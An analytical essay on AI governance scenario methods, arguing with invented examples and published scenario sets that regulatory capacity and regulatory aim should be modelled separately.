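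- *Breakdown*: governments and economies collapse.

In the Policy Reform plot, governments find the political will for a huge effort to meet social and environmental goals. Consumer habits and the main institutions stay much as they are. Strong, coordinated policies redirect the economy, and the world meets its targets for reducing poverty, stabilising the climate and protecting ecosystems and fresh water. Every strong policy in the plot meets its target.

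Hunt and colleagues report ratings for four of the archetypes:

| Archetype | Policies | Society | Environment | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Sustainability Paradigm | Strong | Improves significantly | Improves significantly | Strengthens |
| Policy Reform | Strong | Improves | Improves | Strengthens |
| Market Forces | Weak | Worsens | Worsens | Strengthens significantly |
| Fortress World | Very weak | Worsens substantially | Worsens substantially | Weakens |

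Society and the environment do well in scenarios with strong policies and badly in those with weak ones. The economy is the only exception, doing best under Market Forces.

The "Policies" column doesn't show how much the authorities in Fortress World regulate. They put fresh water and strategic minerals under military control and send militias to suppress unrest. Hunt and colleagues even associate several scenarios of this type with "high regulation", although the table rates the policies "very weak". Both descriptions make sense, because the column refers to social and environmental policies, and these authorities regulate heavily for the benefit of a few. If the reference harm is poverty, Fortress World is partly a capable but misaimed regime, though only partly, because its emergency measures can't keep up with climate change and habitat loss. Someone who saw only the table would think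 Fortress World needed stronger government.

Hunt and colleagues suggest that the popular plots work because audiences draw on places they have seen or heard of, and can imagine living there. Only three of the scenarios they sorted match Breakdown, perhaps because it is the world people least want to consider possible. People can easily picture a government that solves a problem or an elite behind walls. A competent office that does the wrong work may be harder to picture, or may just make a duller story.

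The review is weaker evidence than its numbers make it seem. Hunt and colleagues started with the six archetypes and looked for scenarios that matched, which made matches easier to find. They sorted only about a third of the scenarios they found, and put some of those under more than one archetype. Some scenarios also drew directly on the Global Scenario Group's work, so they would be expected to agree with it. But this borrowing probably doesn't explain all of the agreement. An earlier review of 124 scenarios, some of them older than the Group's, found three archetypes that closely matched the Group's.

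Scenario builders can use the archetypes without ranking futures from good to bad. When Hunt and colleagues placed them on axes for technology and behaviour, they noticed that people might use equally little water in the New Sustainability Paradigm, where they choose to use less, and among the poor of Fortress World, who can't get more.

Recurring plots are documented for sustainability scenarios but only plausible for AI scenarios, where the evidence is thinner. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has roughly the plot of Policy Reform, in which a great political effort succeeds. GO-Science added "Augmented Growth" to its 2026 set to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and this hopeful story also scores highest for both security and cooperation. Security and cooperation don't always go together in the set, though, and "Transformation Economy" is an exception.

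### The diagnosis that institutions lag behind

People who work on AI policy often say that institutions are too slow. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, contrasts regulation that takes years with technology that changes in months. For example, the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act and will find it difficult to amend. If the problem is that governance arrives too late, more governance looks like the solution, and a scenario with plenty of it should go well.

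The Centre for Future Generations recommends building capacity through more technical expertise in government, more agile policy processes and better foresight. But some of the problems it identifies concern aim. It warns that the AI Act may be premature and could commit institutions to a course that doesn't fit how AI develops. Many risks in its scenarios, including disruption to jobs, military uses of AI and concentrated power, also fall outside the Act's scope, so hiring more inspectors to enforce the Act would do little to address them.

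The remedies could still improve aim indirectly. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to evaluate and adapt their rules quickly as AI becomes more capable, which should help them replace an outdated proxy. Faster adaptation would help less with a goal that was wrong from the start, unless someone also asked what the rules were for.

Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments build expertise, ways to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, which they expect to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. The belief that institutions are too slow is therefore easy to document, but it doesn't necessarily lead scenario builders to treat more regulation as safer. The centre holds that belief, yet its scenarios include "Unstable pause", in which companies obey a ban that misses the main danger.

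### Race models in which precautions always work

Formal models can make regulation reduce risk by assumption. In Han and colleagues' race model, only careless developers risk a setback, with probability *p*. Suppose an authority with capacity *C* can make that share of the careless developers take precautions. The average risk for the group is then:

Risk = p(1 − C)

In the model, more enforcement always lowers this risk. The equation has no term for aim, because "precautions" means measures that prevent the setback. Enforcement can still lower welfare, but Han and colleagues don't consider precautions against the wrong danger.

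A modeller can easily add aim as a variable *w*, the share of required precautions that bears on the danger. The risk then becomes p(1 − Cw). Leaving *w* out has the same effect as setting it to 1, which assumes perfect aim. With *p* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.9, enforcement cuts the risk to 0.06 if the aim is perfect, but only to about 0.55 if *w* is 0.1.

That can be a sensible simplification for someone studying competition rather than the design of rules. Not every model makes it, since Laufer and colleagues' game includes a rule that everyone obeys and that lowers safety. The assumption is visible in the mathematics, but its influence on scenario sets is a conjecture, because it isn't clear that scenario teams take much from such models. GO-Science, for example, says that it assembled the evidence for its uncertainties from desk research, expert workshops and peer review.

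### What a client wants to hear

A team may also find it awkward to tell a client that its regime is misaimed. A regulator told that it has too few staff can ask for a bigger budget, but one told that it enforces the wrong rule may have to explain how it spent the budget it already had. A team that wants the client to use its scenarios therefore has a reason to prefer the message about staff.

This is a conjecture, though GO-Science's circumstances make it plausible. Thirteen government bodies contributed to its workshops, and it wants the scenarios to be a shared baseline across government. But this doesn't show that anybody softened a story. The rule against including British policy is enough to explain why no misaimed British regime appears. GO-Science was also willing to describe an American government that dismisses safety concerns, even though this could offend an ally.

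Sponsors have caused problems elsewhere in AI research. Sarma and colleagues describe how the AI company OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced the performance of its o3 model. The case shows why a sponsor's role matters, but it isn't evidence about governments that commission scenarios. Researchers could test the conjecture by comparing drafts with published versions, or checking whether independent teams describe misaimed regimes more often.

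### A field with few outside checks

Whatever causes the default, few people can correct it. Sarma and colleagues find that AGI forecasting has few independent models, and that each influential one typically comes from a single team or individual. Other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results or test them with different assumptions. Forecasters also had no track record on AGI itself when the review came out, because AGI had not arrived. In one analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from failed past predictions.

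Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. Scenario writers also read one another's work. The Centre for Future Generations recommends the OECD's scenarios and *AI 2027* to people who plan for resilience. If several sets of scenarios present strong governance as safe, their agreement may partly reflect shared reading. Shared reading could just as easily spread better ideas, and *AI 2027* itself includes a misaimed regime.

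Supporters of detailed scenarios think that spelling out each step forces critics to name the steps they doubt. Sceptics reply that a scenario can be implausible even if each step is plausible. Neither side has much to examine in a scenario that goes straight from "strong governance" to "blackouts are rare", because it leaves out how the rules stop the attackers.

The RAND review covers scenario methods only briefly and isn't a systematic review. Large language models drafted most of the text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. The review's criticisms are mainly about forecasts, so applying them to scenarios is an inference. Its recommendation to bring in people from other disciplines, such as historians of technology, would suit both forecasting and scenario building. For example, a historian who knew about the American limits on supercomputer exports might well ask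 what an AI rule measures.

### Regulation as a brake

Some accounts of AI's future have the opposite default and treat regulation only as a source of delay. Sarma and colleagues describe a "slow diffusion" position, whose supporters expect AI to transform the economy gradually even if its abilities grow quickly. These supporters expect regulatory approval, worries about liability, the need to reorganise companies and a lack of infrastructure to delay adoption. The description summarises one side of a forecasting debate, not a scenario set, and people on that side may say more about regulation elsewhere.

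In this account, a regulator matters only for how much it delays AI, so more regulation means a later transformation. This is the same single scale from weak to strong, with delay instead of safety at the strong end. A rule that keeps a dangerous diagnostic tool out of hospitals ranks the same as one that keeps out a useful tool, since both slow adoption.

The scale also cannot represent a rule that speeds up adoption. Suppose hospitals avoid a good diagnostic tool because nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes. If a law settled that question, they might start using the tool, and more regulation would then mean less delay.

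One set of scenarios can contain both defaults. In GO-Science's "Slow Burn", legal constraints help keep adoption low, while in "Augmented Growth" international standards help keep AI secure. Both effects are plausible because different rules do different things. But two readers could each take a different story as proof of what "more regulation" does, then argue about the amount of regulation when they have different rules in mind.

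Sarma and colleagues avoid both defaults by writing about "premature or poorly designed regulation", which concerns the timing and quality of rules and leaves open whether there should be more or fewer.

### When it makes sense to vary capacity first

A team can have a good reason to make governance capacity an axis and leave out governance aim. Hunt and colleagues report that practitioners recommend at least two scenarios, and that four seem to be the most an audience can easily engage with, so adding one distinction means leaving out another. If governments currently can't enforce any demanding AI rule, planners may learn most from comparing a future in which governments can with one in which they still can't. Planners may also have little time. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations would not be ready if AGI came as early as some laboratory leaders expect.

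The simple model with two harms supports this argument up to a point. In the version without a side cost, the loss starts at 100. If an authority has a capacity of 0.1, improving its aim from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 4.8, because the authority can do little. Raising its capacity to 0.9 instead lowers the loss by 20.8 if its aim stays at 0.1, and by 59.2 if its aim was already 0.9. So for a very weak authority, varying capacity is more informative than varying aim.

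At a high capacity of 0.9, however, the same improvement in aim lowers the loss by 43.2, about twice the reduction that the badly aimed authority got from all its extra capacity. With a side cost of 40, that extra capacity would have raised the loss by 8. The argument for ignoring aim is therefore good when capacity is low but weak in high-capacity scenarios, where the team is most likely to assume that the rules work.

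A team with room for only four scenarios can deal with much of this problem by using a sentence or two in each strong-governance scenario to state the authority's main rule and the harm it is meant to reduce. In the invented grid, a reader who learned that the main rule was about labels could ask why it would stop anyone from attacking a power station.

Whether enforcement is scarcer than well-aimed rules is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between places and harms. The Centre for Future Generations finds risks outside the AI Act's scope, which suggests that Europe also has a problem with aim.

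## Two-by-two grids that give capacity and aim an axis each

The most direct alternative to a single governance scale is a two-by-two grid with capacity on one axis and aim on the other. Most scenario teams already know the format. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), consultants and organisations use two-by-two grids by default in all their scenario work.

The two-by-two format goes back to Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell. *Using Scenarios* (Chermack, 2022) describes two of his matrices. One, for Shell's French company, crossed the availability of natural gas with whether France would liberalise its oil regime. No notes survive to explain why Wack chose those two factors. The other sorted oil-exporting countries by their reserves and their "absorptive capacity", roughly how much oil income they could put to use. Wack used the second matrix to classify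 countries rather than to write scenarios. A team can use a grid of capacity and aim for both purposes, writing a story for each quadrant and placing real regulators on the grid, as Fukuyama placed states by strength and scope.

### Building the grid

Calder is an invented country with two companies that train leading AI models and one AI regulator. The team starts by choosing a reference harm, because it can't score aim without one. It picks attacks between 2031 and 2035 that are carried out with AI and cut off power or water to at least 100,000 people for more than a day.

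The team then writes anchors, which are descriptions of the two ends of an axis that somebody could check. Chermack recommends three or four short descriptors for each end instead of a single word. Calder's might look like this:

| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity: staff | 30 people, 4 of them engineers | 600 people, 300 of them engineers |
| Capacity: powers | Can advise companies and publish reports | Can enter sites, demand records, fine companies and suspend products |
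| Capacity: inspection | Visits 1 site in 20 each year | Visits every site each year |
| Capacity: compliance | Companies make 4 in 10 of the costly changes it wants | Companies make 9 in 10 |
| Aim: rules | 1 in 10 of its rules and guidelines would reduce the attacks if everyone followed them | 9 in 10 would |
| Aim: effort | Staff spend 10% of their time on those rules | Staff spend 90% |

The compliance row counts only costly changes, since companies will make cheap ones for almost anyone. It also gives the team a capacity score, 0.4 at the low end and 0.9 at the high end. The rows on staff, powers and inspection make that score believable. If a team of 30 with no legal powers gets 90% compliance in a story, the writer has to explain how.

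The aim score is the share of effort, either 0.1 or 0.9. The two aim rows could conflict, for instance if a regulator has excellent rules about power stations but nobody has time to enforce them. Unenforced rules don't protect anyone, so in that case the team should use the effort row.

### Four portraits of Calder in 2032

In all four futures, criminals run capable AI models they have downloaded and altered. Without a regulator, Calder would suffer ten large attacks a year, and ten scandals in which a fake video fools much of the public. The regulator divides its effort between these two problems. The names of the futures share a theme, as GO-Science advises, and state only what the regulator works on and how.

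In "Power Inspectors", the regulator has 600 staff and visits every site each year. When it ordered utilities to disconnect their control systems from the internet, nearly all complied by the deadline despite the expense. Most inspectors spend their days in substations and pumping stations. Fake videos of politicians circulate freely, and the small team that handles complaints about them is a year behind.

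In "Label Inspectors", the regulator also has 600 staff, visits every site each year and gets its way just as often. A company that released an image generator without labels had to withdraw it within a day. Voters can usually tell which campaign videos are artificial. The regulator has just passed a water company because its customer chatbot carries the right label, even though anyone can reach the company's pumps from the internet.

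In "Power Advisers", an office of 30 people knows which substations are vulnerable and writes to the owners recommending changes. Some owners make the changes. The others reply that they will consider them in next year's budget, and the office can do little to make them act.

In "Label Advisers", an office of the same size publishes a guide to labelling AI output, but its staff have not thought about substations. Small companies tend to follow the guide, while large ones follow only the parts that cost them nothing.

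The simple model with two harms supplies the number of attacks, 10(1 − Cw), and the number of scandals, 10(1 − C(1 − w)). Rounded, they are:

| Future | Capacity (C) | Share of effort on attacks (w) | Attacks a year | Fake-video scandals a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Inspectors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 9 |
| Label Inspectors | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 2 |
| Power Advisers | 0.4 | 0.9 | 6 | 10 |
| Label Advisers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 | 6 |

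Power Inspectors and Label Inspectors both have a large, well-funded regulator that companies obey, so they would be the same future on a single scale, but on the grid they differ by seven attacks a year.

### Testing a licence for frontier training

Suppose Calder's parliament is considering giving the regulator a new power to license the training of frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models. Nobody could train one without a licence.

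Testing this policy on Calder's scenarios is difficult because they consist almost entirely of the government's own policies, which GO-Science leaves out of its scenarios. Dammers, van 't Klooster and colleagues (2019), in *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, point out that companies often separate their own policy strictly from the world around them, but that governments usually can't. Nobody can explore a country's economic future, for example, without considering its economic policy. One solution they suggest is to continue the main features of existing policy in every scenario and treat a proposal as a departure from that trend. In Calder, the regulator therefore keeps the staff, powers and priorities described in its portrait, and only the licence changes.

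A team that considered only a weak and a strong future would find the decision easy. In the weak future, developers ignore the regulator, and a licence would give the regulator something to withhold. In the strong future, the team has already assumed that attacks are rare, so the licence is redundant at worst. The team would probably recommend the licence, along with funding for more staff.

With the grid, the team has to work out what each regulator would use its licences for:

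| Future | Use of the licence | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Power Inspectors | Developers must show that a model won't help people break into control systems | Robust, though the licence doesn't cover models trained abroad |
| Label Inspectors | Developers must show that users can't remove the labels | Needs modification: developers comply, and the attacks go on |
| Power Advisers | The conditions are sensible, but nobody can check a training run | Needs modification: the office needs engineers |
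| Label Advisers | Developers promise to add labels, and nobody checks | Needs modification: the office needs engineers and different conditions |

If the licence raises capacity by 0.1 in every future, it prevents about one attack a year where the regulator concentrates on power and water, but about one every ten years in the two label futures. It could do damage in Label Inspectors if developers moved people from security work to perfecting their labels.

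The case for more staff also depends on aim. Turning Power Advisers into Power Inspectors prevents four or five attacks a year, while turning Label Advisers into Label Inspectors prevents one every two years. In the weak-to-strong test, both changes look the same.

The Label Inspectors future also gives the team reason to add safeguards that the weak-to-strong test wouldn't suggest. One is a duty to reassess targets each year. The regulator would have to list its licence conditions, explain which ones bear on the attacks named in the law, and replace the rest. If this raised the share of effort on attacks from 0.1 to 0.5, Label Inspectors would have between five and six attacks a year instead of nine. Even a one-in-ten chance of that would prevent more attacks on average than the licence does in that future. Another body, perhaps the energy ministry, should supply the number of attacks, because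 the regulator's own figures cover labels and look excellent despite the attacks.

Another safeguard is a review date, on which the licensing power lapses unless parliament renews it. This limits the damage in Label Inspectors, but in Power Inspectors developers may put off expensive changes in the hope that the power will lapse. A team that considers both futures might prefer a law that keeps the licensing power in place but makes the licence conditions expire every three years. The regulator would then have to justify its conditions again without losing its authority in the meantime.

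These results depend on invented numbers and on the assumption that the regulator would use a new power for its old priorities. But a new law might change those priorities by bringing in new staff and more attention from parliament. The team can also test this by asking what in the law would cause the change.

### Axes that can vary independently

GO-Science wants a grid's axes to be independent so that the four stories contrast. For capacity and aim, this requirement applies mainly to the definitions. Capable regulators may tend to have better aim, and the grid can accommodate that. But if a high score on either axis implies a high score on the other by definition, two of the four cells must be empty.

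The definitions of axes can easily overlap. UNDP suggests an axis for the pace of AI adoption that runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption", which leaves no place for adoption that is rapid and uneven. GO-Science's scenarios for a net zero society have an axis for economic growth and technical progress, with several narrower axes grouped under it. At the high-growth end, low-carbon transport is cheaper and more desirable, so a future with rapid growth and cheap high-carbon cars is hard to place.

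Climate researchers have dealt with a similar overlap. van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013), in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*, cross the strength of human-caused warming with five paths that society might take. These paths include governance, technology and inequality but exclude climate policy, so researchers can combine each path with different amounts of warming. Kriegler, Edmonds and colleagues (2014), in *A new scenario framework for climate change research*, add assumptions about the goals of climate policy, its measures and the obstacles to carrying it out. Because a goal for cutting emissions largely repeats the warming axis, they also define a reduced set of assumptions without such goals, which researchers can vary while holding warming and society fixed.

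Calder's team has to trim its anchors in the same way. If it measured aim by the number of staff who work on attacks, Label Inspectors would score 60 (10% of 600) and Power Advisers 27 (90% of 30). Label Inspectors would seem to have the better aim, even though it neglects the attacks, because the measure depends partly on size. Measuring the share of effort avoids this. The team also has to keep the number of attacks, an output measure, out of both sets of anchors.

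A team can quickly check whether its anchors overlap by describing each of the two mixed cells in one sentence. If it can't do so without contradicting an anchor, the anchors overlap.

### When a cell looks implausible

A cell can look implausible even when the anchors are fine. For example, someone in the workshop may object that 600 competent inspectors would surely notice they were checking the wrong thing.

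The team can look for a series of events that would lead to the situation in the cell. In Calder, parliament might have passed the labelling law after an election scandal and written the inspectors' duties into it. The inspectors might then know all about the exposed pumps but have no authority to act. If the team finds no convincing series of events, less extreme anchors may help, such as 30% of effort on attacks instead of 10%.

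The team should also ask whether the cell is implausible or only unwelcome. Dammers and colleagues warn that a study's intended readers may not want it to include developments they consider negative, such as the disintegration of the European Union in a study for a department in Brussels. A regulator that commissions scenarios could easily feel the same way about Label Inspectors.

A cell may stay empty if no consistent story fits it. Van Vuuren and colleagues don't expect researchers to fill every cell of the climate matrix. For instance, a society that adopts clean energy for reasons other than climate may be inconsistent with the highest level of warming. They describe some other combinations as only less likely, such as every country joining a climate agreement in an otherwise fragmented world. Low likelihood is a weaker reason to leave a cell empty, because a government may want to prepare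 for an unlikely future if it would be bad enough.

Some cells are also worse to drop than others. Calder's team could drop Label Advisers and still have a future with a misaimed regulator. If it dropped Label Inspectors, every remaining future with high capacity would have few attacks, and the team would again be assuming that strong governance works.

### Boxes or degrees

*Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Ramirez and Wilkinson, 2014) shows that interpretations of the two-by-two matrix vary significantly even within one school of scenario planning, and contrasts two of them, the grid and the frames. In Chermack's illustration, the ends of a grid's axes are absolutes, such as yes and no or on and off, while the ends of frames are matters of degree, such as more and less or darker and lighter.

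Read as a grid, Calder's matrix has four boxes, because the regulator either can or can't enforce its rules and either does or doesn't deal with the attacks. This gives officials four definite worlds in which to test a policy. Chermack cautions that absolutes easily produce a good scenario, a bad one and one for the status quo. Absolutes also make it hard to show gradual change. The American limits on supercomputer exports lost their aim over several years, but a matrix of boxes would have shown them moving from one box to another all at once.

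Frames suit aim better, since few regulators ignore a serious harm completely. Even the regulator in Label Inspectors spends 10% of its effort on the attacks. A practical compromise is to score both axes by degree but set each story at one stated point, as the portraits do.

Once the stories are written, the team also has to decide whether to keep the axes. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt's metaphors for the axes include a scaffold, which is taken down when the building is finished, and a backbone, which stays. For capacity and aim, the published version should keep the axes and the scores, because a reader who gets only the stories may remember two large, busy regulators and classify both as "strong".

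### Making room for AI progress and rivalry

A grid that uses both axes for governance has none left for how capable AI becomes or how hard the United States and China compete over it. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide to the technique, warns that two-by-two grids tend to produce exaggerated versions of the present. This is more likely when neither axis concerns technology, because the team may imagine 2032 with today's AI and a larger regulator.

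One remedy is to use the same AI trajectory for the whole grid. The team first writes a page about the world outside Calder, in which, for example, AI progresses fast and the two great powers share very little. It then sets all four governance stories in that world. The climate framework is a precedent, since van Vuuren and colleagues let policy assumptions vary within one path of social development.

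Nesting keeps the number of stories at four, but the results hold only for the chosen trajectory. If AI progressed slowly, the attackers' tools would be weaker and the licence might not be worthwhile. If rivalry grew worse, the government might tell its inspectors to stop slowing down Calder's two AI companies. Covering a second trajectory would require eight stories, and van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that a matrix with many cells can be hard to explain.

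The other remedy is to keep an axis for AI progress and split only the strong end of governance by aim. In the invented grid at the start, splitting only the fast-progress, strong-governance quadrant gives five stories, the same number as GO-Science's current set. Aim matters most in that quadrant because capacity is high. In Calder, better aim prevents seven attacks a year among the inspectors but only three among the advisers.

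If Calder's team had split only the strong end, it would still have arrived at the duty to reassess targets, because the set would have included Label Inspectors. But it would have missed that hiring engineers helps Power Advisers far more than Label Advisers, because those two futures would have been combined. Nesting is therefore better for testing a particular power, such as the licence. Splitting the strong end is probably better for a general set that many departments will use for different purposes, since most of them need some variation in AI itself.

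### Two rival priorities instead of right and wrong

One objection to the grid is that "misaimed" is a verdict. Naming the reference harm in advance answers part of this, but officials who see an axis from "misaimed" to "well aimed" still know at once which end they are supposed to like. Chermack advises against ends that are simply good and bad, and has had the best results with ends that differ in kind.

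Calder's team could relabel the aim axis so that it runs from "attacks first" to "deception first" without changing the stories or numbers. Readers who worry about blackouts and readers who worry about fake videos could then use the same grid, and both could see the drawbacks of the future they prefer. Power Inspectors, for example, has only two attacks but nine scandals.

Unlike the OECD's grid, which gives each of its two priorities its own axis and so has none left for capacity, this one puts its two priorities at opposite ends of a single axis. More effort on one therefore means less on the other. That is realistic for a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but less so for rules that serve both purposes. For example, a rule that made developers guard their models against theft might reduce both the attacks and the fake videos.

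An axis with rival priorities at its ends also misses some kinds of bad aim. A regulator might put attacks first but measure the wrong thing, such as whether every utility has a written security plan, whatever the plan says. It would sit at the "attacks first" end even though it prevented very few attacks. A regulator that mainly protects Calder's two AI companies from competitors wouldn't belong at either end. An axis from misaimed to well aimed can cover both cases, as long as the team counts only effort that would reduce the attacks if everyone followed the rules.

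Climate frameworks offer little help with this choice. *Bridging the policy-modelling divide*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, sorts climate policy into aims and implementation, much as the grid does. But the aims in its scenarios, such as limiting warming to 1.5°C or to well below 2°C, all concern the same harm and differ in ambition, whereas people who worry about AI often disagree about which harm comes first.

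The choice can depend on who chose the reference harm. If Calder's parliament has already made preventing the attacks the regulator's legal purpose, the team can use "misaimed" and "well aimed", because the standard is parliament's and not the team's own. If the team chose the harm itself, rival priorities are fairer to readers who would have chosen another. The team can then add a note to each story on how much of the regulator's work would reduce the harm the regulator puts first, so that readers don't mistake the office that collects security plans for one that prevents attacks.

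## Scenario methods that use more than two axes

A team that needs more than two axes can work with five, seven or fourteen factors and choose its scenarios afterwards. These methods can include both governance capacity and governance aim, alongside AI progress and international rivalry, but they require many more judgments. A team that assumes strong governance is safe can also build that assumption into any of them.

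### From 32 combinations to five stories

*Morphological analysis* means listing the possible states of several factors, combining them and removing the combinations that seem inconsistent. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a simple version in 2023 to build the set published as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five critical ones: AI capability, access to AI systems, safety, use and global cooperation. It gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It then tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes and dropped combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. Thirteen were left, and experts voted for the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

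Judging outcomes in pairs keeps the work small. Five axes with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to judge, and rejecting a pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three axes can take any value.

GO-Science called the two-ended axes unrealistically binary and scored the finished scenarios from 1 to 5 to restore some detail. On global cooperation, the five scenarios scored 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so none came near the cooperative end. Cooperative futures could have dropped out in the consistency check or the vote. GO-Science also deliberately avoided largely favourable scenarios, and cooperative futures may have looked favourable. But a cooperative future isn't necessarily favourable, because countries can cooperate closely on a rule that doesn't address the danger.

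### Why the 2026 split is a precedent

In the 2023 set, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "AI 'Wild West'" both scored 3 for use, so that score did not show which one was mainly about job losses. In 2026, GO-Science made labour displacement a separate sixth axis, so "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" can both have widespread adoption while AI mainly helps workers in one and replaces them in the other.

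This is a precedent for separating capacity from aim. In both cases, one label covers two things that can vary separately, and the right policy depends on which has changed. A government facing low adoption needs different measures from one facing high unemployment, just as a regulator without inspectors needs different help from one with the wrong rules.

Capacity and aim are not an exact parallel to adoption and job losses, because job losses are partly a consequence of adoption. CFG left job loss out of its list of core factors because it considered it "downstream", meaning largely determined by other factors. Aim is not downstream of capacity unless capable authorities reliably end up with good aims, so the case for separating capacity from aim is stronger than the case for separating adoption from job losses.

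A team that gives two factors separate axes may still vary them together. GO-Science acknowledges that its 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, even though legal or cultural barriers could keep adoption low. A team could easily link governance capacity and aim in the same way.

### Adding capacity and aim to the original five axes

Suppose a team adds two-ended axes for capacity and aim to the five GO-Science used in 2023. The team chooses an American authority, in keeping with GO-Science's rule of leaving out British policy. It takes its reference harm from the "less safe" end of the safety axis, where people have put AI into critical systems without adequate safeguards.

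Seven two-ended axes give 128 combinations. Each of the original 32 worlds comes in four versions, one for each mix of capacity and aim. In 32 of the 128 combinations, a capable authority has a bad aim, and in 16 of those, AI is also unsafe.

The team now has 84 pairs to judge instead of 40. One expert strikes out the pair "high capacity" and "less safe" because it seems wrong to them that a capable regulator would let AI become unsafe. A colleague strikes out "high capacity" and "bad aim" for much the same reason.

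| Pairs struck out | Combinations left | With high capacity | With high capacity and bad aim | With high capacity and unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| High capacity with less safe | 96 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Also high capacity with bad aim | 80 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Two quick judgments out of 84 have restored the assumption that the team added an axis to avoid. After the first deletion, AI is safe in every future with a capable authority, whatever that authority's aim. The deletion also removes futures in which a capable authority has the right aim but fails because the technical problem is too hard, as in one of Barnett and Scher's examples.

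### How to protect the unwelcome combinations

A team can require a stated reason for every deletion. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, distinguishes three kinds of constraint. Some pairs are contradictions in terms, some are highly improbable on practical grounds, and a norm rules out others. Ritchey advises teams to use the last kind carefully and label it clearly.

"High capacity" and "less safe" do not logically contradict each other if the team has defined capacity by staff, powers and compliance. An expert who calls the pair improbable would need evidence that capable authorities hardly ever leave a harm unaddressed, and Mexico City's driving ban is evidence against that. If the expert's real objection is that the pair is unwelcome, labelling the objection that way keeps readers from mistaking a preference for a finding.

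CFG combined nine yes-or-no factors, which gives 512 combinations, and published its rules for leaving some out. One rule excludes futures with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. Applied strictly, this rule removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. Because the rule is public, someone who thinks open models are mostly harmless can see that CFG's scenarios don't test that view. Readers can also catch errors, such as the code CFG printed for this rule, which seems to describe the futures with misuse that CFG meant to keep.

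Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that the check also tests whether the concepts are clear. Disagreement between experts is therefore useful. If one expert accepts "high capacity" with "less safe" and another rejects it, the facilitator can ask both to describe the authority they have in mind. One may be thinking of an office with many inspectors and the other of a country with few accidents. The team should then rewrite the definition of capacity and repeat the check.

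The vote could also eliminate every scenario in which a capable authority has a bad aim. At GO-Science's rate of 13 in 32, the team would keep 52 of the 128 combinations. Suppose a quarter of those have a capable authority with a bad aim. Experts who picked five at random would miss all of them about 22% of the time. Experts don't pick at random, however, and they may find a war more interesting than a misdirected office. Reserving one of the five places for a capable regime with a bad aim before the vote would be safer.

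A misaimed regime can also enter a set after the combinations have been chosen. CFG's factor for an international safety agreement is a yes or no, and a yes requires at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, to restrict the development of advanced models. The release ban in "Unstable pause" wouldn't count, because only two countries agree to it and companies may keep developing models, so CFG's list gives that world the same entry as one with no agreement. CFG revised its stories for months with a group of 20 experts, and the misaimed ban presumably came from the writing rather than from the factors. Relying on writers in this way may produce a good story but doesn't guarantee one.

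### Cross-impact balance analysis

Analysts use morphological analysis to check whether two states can occur together, and *cross-impact balance analysis* to check whether the states in a combination would sustain one another. As the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains, analysts list the factors and their possible states, then score how strongly each state promotes or inhibits the states of the other factors. The scores can come from experts or published research. An algorithm then looks for consistent scenarios, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page from ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed the method. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in the state that the other factors, taken together, favour most.

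Calder, the invented country with one AI regulator, can serve as an example. The regulator's capacity is high or low, it aims at attacks or at labels, and the large AI companies have strong or weak influence over its rules. Capacity depends on the national budget, so nothing else here pushes on it. The team agrees on these scores:

| State | Push on aim (+ towards attacks, − towards labels) | Push on company influence (+ stronger, − weaker) |
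|---|---|---|
| High capacity | +1 | −1 |
| Low capacity | −1 | +1 |
| Aim at attacks | | −2 |
| Aim at labels | | +2 |
| Strong company influence | −2 | |
| Weak company influence | +2 | |

The team reasons that skilled staff are more likely to notice exposed water pumps and depend less on company experts. Large companies prefer labels to expensive security work, and label rules add to these companies' influence by burdening their smaller rivals more.

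One future combines high capacity, an aim at labels and strong company influence. Capacity pushes the aim towards attacks by 1 and the companies push it towards labels by 2, for a total of −1, so the aim stays on labels. The label rules raise company influence by 2 and the regulator's capacity lowers it by 1, so influence stays strong and the capable but misaimed regime is self-consistent.

With weak company influence, the pushes on aim would be +1 toward labels and +2 toward the attacks, so the regulator would turn to the attacks. A future with a capable regulator that polices labels is therefore self-consistent only when the companies are influential. Four of the eight combinations are self-consistent, one for each mix of capacity and aim. Company influence is strong in the two where the regulator polices labels and weak in the two where it polices the attacks.

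If the experts think capable regulators nearly always find the right target, they might raise capacity's push on aim from 1 to 3. The total in the misaimed future then becomes +1, so that future fails the test. The weak regulator with a good aim also fails, because its low capacity now pushes the aim towards labels by 3, while weak company influence pushes back by only 2. Only a capable regulator with a good aim and a weak one with a bad aim still pass the test, and these are the two ends of a single governance scale.

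The result therefore depends on one number, which little evidence supports. The number is in the table, so anyone who doubts it can change it and rerun the analysis. If it is exactly 2, the pushes balance and both mixed futures remain.

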